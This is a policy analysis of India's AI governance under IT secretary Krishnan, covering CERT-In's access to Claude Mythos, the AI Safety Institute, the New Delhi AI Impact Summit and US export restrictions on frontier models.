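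By 4 June several Indian organisations in cybersecurity, telecoms and finance had early access to Mythos. Anthropic had extended the programme to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and the Indian share was still in single digits, according to KNN India's *India Joins Anthropic's Global Cybersecurity Initiative With Access To Claude Mythos* (2026). CERT-In had not joined but might do so later. Krishnan said on 13 July that the government was still negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities, and that American export restrictions were a hurdle.

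In the meantime CERT-In had set up what he called a "war room", an isolated environment where staff used other AI models to find and repair flaws in software. In *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), he described it as a "dry run" for Mythos. He explained that Mythos mattered because it had proved able to find the unfixed weaknesses in much widely used software. These had remained because they seemed minor, cost too much to repair or had escaped notice.

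It is less clear how good the substitutes were. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) quoted Krishnan as saying they were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), covering the same 3 July event, reported him as saying that existing models could do 60% to 70% of the testing. These are different claims, and he named no benchmark for either. The second is more useful, but even if it is right, the remaining flaws are the ones only the strongest models can find, and they will still be unfixed when an attacker gets hold of such a model.

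By mid-July Krishnan was treating cybersecurity as a central part of AI policy. On 13 July, at the launch of a report on threats to the financial sector, he said that AI governance should give "due primacy" to cybersecurity and to keeping systems running during an attack (Deccan Chronicle, *India Must Build Resilient Software And Hardware Systems To Withstand Cyber Threats*). He acknowledged that AI helps defenders as well as attackers. The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026) quoted him as saying that there was "no other option but to build domestic capacity". This is a reasonable long-term aim, but CERT-In needed a foreign model that year, and he was negotiating for one.

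CERT-In got access to Claude Mythos around the start of November, about seven months after Anthropic announced the programme. Ministry sources told the Press Trust of India that the agency would send material to the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) described tests on limited datasets in an isolated environment. The agency is cautious because the government worries about data going abroad. Giving a foreign company's model the code of a national payment system could reveal much about the system's weak points. This caution will also slow the gain in security.

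The same sources wanted sector regulators to lead on AI rules, because the risks are much greater in critical infrastructure and a strict rule from MeitY "affects everyone". The telecoms regulator had just proposed that operators adopt board-approved AI policies and report serious AI incidents.

### A human in the loop

Krishnan has called for human oversight of AI at least twice, for slightly different reasons. In December 2025, he predicted that "humans-in-the-loop" would be needed for "a much longer time" because AI models still hallucinate, meaning that they state false things as fact. At an event in New Delhi on 4 August 2026, he said India must "ensure that there is always a human in the loop", according to NDTV's *India's IT Secretary Says Humans Must Always Remain In The Loop*, so that "we don't accidentally get something wrong" and so that AI makes the person doing the job more capable.

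Krishnan did not say which decisions need human review, what the reviewer must check or whether the planned law would require it. Whether oversight works depends on these details, because an official who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day will soon stop reading them. Human review guards against honest mistakes but not against cyberattacks, the risk he was stressing that summer, because criminals can use AI without it.

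A search of Krishnan's published speeches and interviews found no statement on the loss of human control over AI, misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) or catastrophic risk. His views on these risks are therefore unknown. At a Microsoft event in Bangalore, apparently in November 2024, the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, warned that nobody knew how things would turn out once a model could improve itself. Krishnan spoke at the same event about deepfakes in elections and India's plan for an AI safety institute.

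### What the Safety Institute does

Krishnan said in Bangalore that AI safety institutes seemed to be "the flavour of the day", according to Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*. He added that India was trying to set one up "in order to understand this better". After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Britain had opened the first such institute, to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed.

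Indian opinion was divided on whether to copy them. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, found one camp that wanted an institute because it would give India and other poorer countries a say in global standards, and because the government lacked the skills to test AI systems itself. The other camp, which included people in industry and government, feared one more regulator and suspected India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, proposed a network built around a leading technical university, with rule-making left to the ministries.

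The government chose something close to this. Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025. It has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre inside the IndiaAI Mission coordinates universities, research bodies and companies that do the work as separate projects. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) said the institute would develop Indian research using Indian datasets, suited to the country's social and linguistic diversity. This fits Krishnan's concern about models that lack knowledge of India.

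A few days later Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported the conclusions of a discussion among more than 20 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers and should instead advise regulators, develop tests and promote voluntary standards. This eases fears of another regulator, but it means the institute cannot make a company hand over a model. The British institute also lacked this power at first and relied on voluntary agreements with developers, so the arrangement can work if developers think the institute is worth dealing with.

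The first round of funding supported eight projects. In October 2025 the government chose five more from over 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), which made thirteen. Most are at public universities and technical institutes, and Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of an official release of 27 July 2026, lists several of them:

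- detection of deepfakes, at IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, and of faked voices in real time, at IIT Kharagpur
- medical AI free of bias, at NIT Raipur
- training models on private data without gathering it in one place, at IIT Delhi
- "machine unlearning", or making a trained model forget particular data, at IIT Jodhpur

These subjects are worthwhile and match Krishnan's concerns about privacy and bias fairly well, but none of the listed projects tests whether a frontier model can hack into a bank.

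The projects are also very cheap. The ministry told the parliamentary committee that the Mission's Safe & Trusted AI pillar, which pays for the projects and houses the institute, had Rs 20.46 crore for five years. That is about $2.5 million, or 0.2% of the Mission's outlay. The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies, and over 200 times as much for computing power. If the thirteen projects shared the whole sum, each would receive about Rs 1.6 crore, or roughly $190,000. That is enough for a university team to do good work on deepfake detection, but it would not pay for a group of specialists to test each frontier model as it comes out.

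It is unclear whether the institute exists as an organisation. According to the summary of the July 2026 release, the government has set it up, but at about the same time ministers were telling Parliament that it was still "being established". Neither the launch statement nor the accounts of the July release mention staff numbers, a separate budget, a published evaluation of any model or an agreement with a frontier developer. Some of these may exist without having attracted notice, but a testing body that had examined a major model would normally publicise it.

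The Mythos episode was the obvious occasion for a body like the Safety Institute, since the government urgently needed to know what a foreign model could do to Indian systems. The government turned to CERT-In, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, and press reports of the response do not mention the institute. CERT-In was a sensible choice for repairing software, because that is its job. But it has access to Mythos to find flaws in Indian code, and it is not clear that anyone in the Indian government is responsible for testing frontier models for other dangers.

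## What does Krishnan want from AI summits and from the countries that build frontier models?

Krishnan wants international summits to help poorer countries get and use AI, and he puts safety second. He wants the United States, whose companies build most frontier models, to promise that access will not suddenly stop. In February 2026, he got much of what he wanted at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Four months later, the US government restricted two new models on national security grounds, and India had no say in the decision.

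### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first of these summits, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 signatories of its declaration warned of serious harm from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments, and governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave far more attention to investment. India's summit opened on 16 February 2026 and was the first in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

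Krishnan told CSIS on 8 December 2025 that India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" towards what AI could do for human development. He linked this to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who had told officials not to look at AI with fear. Krishnan called the Seoul meeting the "Innovation Summit", but safety was still one of its main themes, so the move away from safety was less smooth than that name suggests.

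His main reason was that AI gives poorer countries a chance to catch up by raising productivity. A country with too few doctors could equip them with AI tools for diagnosis, and teachers could use AI to teach better. He also wanted the summit to include poor countries, women and disabled people, to spread access to AI resources, and to encourage supply chains that do not depend on one region.

These are good reasons to widen the agenda, but they don't make safety less important. A tool that reads scans will help most where doctors are scarce, and those places also have the fewest people who can notice its mistakes.

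Shortly before the summit, Krishnan said in The Federal's interview *AI Impact Summit* that innovation should come before regulation and that "the next priority is to ensure that it causes no harm". On job losses, he cited NITI Aayog figures of about 2 million jobs lost to AI and 4 million created.

### The offer to the Global South

India's offer to other poor countries is based on what it has already built cheaply. Krishnan cited the IndiaAI Mission's shared computing power and local models, but the most developed part of the offer is digital public infrastructure, basic online systems that both public bodies and private companies can build on.

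He described it to CSIS in layers. Aadhaar, a biometric identity system, covers about 98% of the population. India has more than a billion phone connections, and nearly every household has a bank account. Together these let people pay each other by phone, even for a few vegetables. About 600 million people use DigiLocker, an online store for official documents, which lets a foreign university check an Indian degree without stamps from several government offices.

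AI would be another layer on top of digital identity and payment systems, as in Krishnan's example of lending to street vendors. The idea is sensible, but most of its value comes from the payment records. A country where vendors still deal in cash would have to build those systems first, which could take years, given that India's identity system, Aadhaar, is itself more than a decade old.

Krishnan openly admitted that, beyond lending, "there aren't very many obvious use cases immediately". He was less careful about privacy, describing Aadhaar's data as "completely safe" when the DPDP Act was not fully in force. A lender that reads a poor person's every transaction learns much more than whether they can repay a loan, so a country that copies the system will also need privacy rules.

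India has agreements with many countries in the Global South on digital public infrastructure, and Krishnan wanted to add AI to them. He presented this as an exchange in which India would also learn from the others.

He was more modest about India's role in making rules. In the Hindu interview carried by LexisNexis, he said India could be a natural leader in affordable technology, but "not necessarily in AI governance or regulation". Asked whether India wanted a new international body for AI ethics and safety, he said he didn't really know whether there would be another organisation like the Solar Alliance, which India founded with France. He preferred working through existing arrangements such as the UN's Global Digital Compact. India had some experience to draw on from chairing the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, in 2024.

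### What the summit produced

In December, Krishnan had told CSIS to expect a leaders' declaration, documents from seven working groups, company investments and a chance for start-ups to find users for their applications. The summit produced most of this, at least nominally.

The declaration was released on 21 February, backed by 88 countries and international organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, later gave the total as 91. The signatories include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. This was a diplomatic success for India, particularly because the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

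Such broad agreement is easier to reach on a declaration that binds no one. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, and it sets no deadlines and commits no money. Krishnan had hoped the summit would set a clear agenda for how each area of work "gets funded", but the declaration falls short of that.

All seven working groups produced results, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions, and guides to retraining workers. In most cases the signatories only "take note" of these, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without promising to follow it.

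The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. A short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that "enable innovation". It also welcomes the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools and benchmarks that could help countries that cannot afford their own. But it contains no request to test frontier models before release, and no guidance on what a government should do if a model proves dangerous.

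*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two separate voluntary commitments by AI companies. The companies agreed to publish anonymised information on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The testing commitment fits Krishnan's complaint that foreign models contain too little knowledge about India. It could also help with safety, if the companies check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hindi.

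The investment figures were the most impressive and need the most careful reading. Vaishnaw, the minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and deep technology within two years. The two largest pledges, from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but Reliance's is spread over seven years and Adani's runs to 2035. Spent evenly, they would provide a little over $50 billion in the first two years.

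### Did New Delhi neglect safety?

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thought so. He told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. Others found the event more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

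The talk in the corridors probably came too late to change the declaration. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated on 10 February, six days before the summit opened, already contained the same passage on security. The organisers held discussions of safety, including a roundtable on AI agents that covered accountability and cybersecurity, but only after they had settled what governments would sign.

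The strongest support for India's approach came from Washington. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who heads the White House science office, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the Paris summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He also rejected centralised global oversight of AI and urged countries to build on American technology, arguing that sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology" rather than waiting for self-sufficiency. His government had a commercial interest in this advice. The Singapore research institute ISAS (2026) noted that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up exports of the "American AI stack", from chips to models.

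Krishnan's own defence is better because it doesn't depend on American sales. Most countries have no frontier model to regulate, and a meeting that only discussed the dangers of such models would offer them little. But a declaration with seven themes had room for a paragraph on testing. Leaving it out may have helped bring in the United States, but India also gave up a chance to claim a role for itself and others in deciding which models are too dangerous to release and who may use them.

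### "We can't have abrupt cut-offs"

That decision soon affected India directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company then cut off access to both models worldwide without warning.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, had warned of this in New Delhi. He said governments and hospitals that rely on AI need control of "the turn-on and turn-off button". He had a commercial interest in saying so, because Mistral sells an alternative to American models, but the June order proved him right.

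Dependence on foreign models is a governance problem because Indian law can control how people in India use a model, but can't make a foreign government let India have it. If a bank assessed those street vendors with an American model, an order from Washington could stop the lending, and no Indian court could restart it. Hosting the model on an Indian server would not solve this, since the June order applied to foreign users wherever the server was.

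It also weakens India's position as a regulator. Krishnan's ministry can't examine a model it can't access, and it may hesitate to impose strict rules on a company whose help it needs. In July 2026 he was planning guardrails for AI platforms while negotiating for access to Claude Mythos.

Krishnan raised the matter in Washington on 25 June, during a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to build supply chains for chips and AI without China. India was absent when the group began in December 2025. Bhandari (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, recalled concerns that India had missed a chance to help shape semiconductor supply chains. India joined on 20 February, during its own AI summit.

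Krishnan said, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He reported that the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". He told Seth of a narrower promise, that access to technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance."

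The narrower version of the promise covers only models that India already has. Krishnan said the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. The Americans could therefore keep the promise and still refuse India the next model.

The American side was also less definite in public. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, called the talks sensitive and spoke of a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). The Pax Silica declaration is not much more definite. Its members "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", as The Korea Times (2025) quoted it, and Singapore's government has described the declaration as non-binding.

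An unwritten assurance is still worth having, because breaking it would embarrass Washington. But it did not immediately get India into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity programme. The two governments were still discussing access on 3 July, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity* (2026), and *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* reported on 13 July that the Indian government was still seeking it.

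In Washington, Krishnan again said that countries should not be "over-dependent on any one geography", according to Patel's *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (2026). Pax Silica may reduce India's dependence on China, but it ties India more closely to the United States for frontier models, just after the United States cut off its access. Indian models would help, and so would openly published ones, which nobody can switch off once India has downloaded them. But several open models come from Chinese companies, which makes them an awkward choice for a member of Pax Silica. After the June order, the government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

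### Comparing notes on regulation

Krishnan has also used these contacts to prepare for the AI law he began to support in July. Prokerala reported on 19 July that he said India had discussed possible AI rules with other governments, including the EU and the members of Pax Silica. The EU has a comprehensive AI Act, but at the June summit 35 nations signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth regulatory environment", and Helberg said the future of AI would depend on "who builds first", not on who regulates first.

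The two camps overlap, since the EU joined Pax Silica on the day of that statement, and nothing in its text rules out an Indian AI law. But Krishnan did not name any European rule that India might adopt or reject, so his remark reveals little about what the law will contain. The same report said only that the government did not intend to copy either the EU's Act or the lighter approach the United States first took.

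On 29 September President Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian industry experts argued against copying it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). They wanted a framework suited to India's languages, scale and focus on applications, but disagreed on whether voluntary measures would be enough. India is not a party to the accord, so it would need its own agreements with the companies, or a law, to hold them to similar promises.
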